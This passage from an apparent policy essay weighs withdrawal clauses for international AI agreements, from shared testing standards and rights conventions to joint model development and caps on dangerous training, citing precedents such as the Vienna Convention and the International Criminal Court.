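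Negotiators could also allow exit only when several members leave together. This would stop one erratic government from leaving alone but still let a group with a shared complaint leave. It would also trap an isolated member, and a joint departure would do more damage than a single one. In an agreement between only the United States and China, the rule would in effect require mutual consent. The closest precedent is the Vienna Convention's rule on leaving by consent. The coordinated departures from the landmine convention suggest that neighbours facing the same threat could easily meet such a condition, whether or not their reasons were good.

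### Four kinds of agreement

Countries that share standards for testing AI or reporting accidents would lose little if one member left. Its companies would probably still follow the standards to sell their products elsewhere. Free exit on a few months' notice suits this kind of agreement because it encourages countries to join, and because outdated standards are a bigger risk than departures.

A rights convention needs different terms because the departing state's own people bear most of the loss. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets a government leave in less than four months, which gives voters and national courts little time to react. Hungary stayed in the International Criminal Court because an election took place during its year-long notice period. A better clause would require a year's notice and a parliamentary vote, and would keep the state responsible for violations committed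 before it left. It should still permit withdrawal, since a democracy may honestly conclude that the convention is mistaken.

In a joint development project, the main question about withdrawal is who keeps the technology. Smaller partners need a right to leave because the largest may outvote them, and they should be able to recover some of their investment, as Britain did from the European Investment Bank. But if the leading country could leave with the finished model, its partners might lose most of what they had paid for, so a withdrawal clause should let a state leave without taking the model. Forethought's proposal to divide encrypted models among the founders could help enforce this, though its draft omits a right to leave.

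A cap or ban on dangerous training needs the strictest exit terms, since compensation could not repair a catastrophe. But leaving out an exit right could keep the United States or China from joining. A more realistic clause would require 12 months' notice, continuous inspection and monitoring of the departing state's chips. Since this notice period is longer than Finke's four months, the parties should also agree in advance on a fast procedure for raising the cap together, so that no member has to leave to compete if an outsider begins to catch up.

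How much further the terms should go depends on how dangerous the forbidden systems are. If Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence built with current methods would probably destroy humanity, taking a departing state's chips is a reasonable condition for letting it leave. If the danger is much smaller, the same rule could trap countries in a ban that deprives them of useful technology and that only ends when the two states on the council decide it should.
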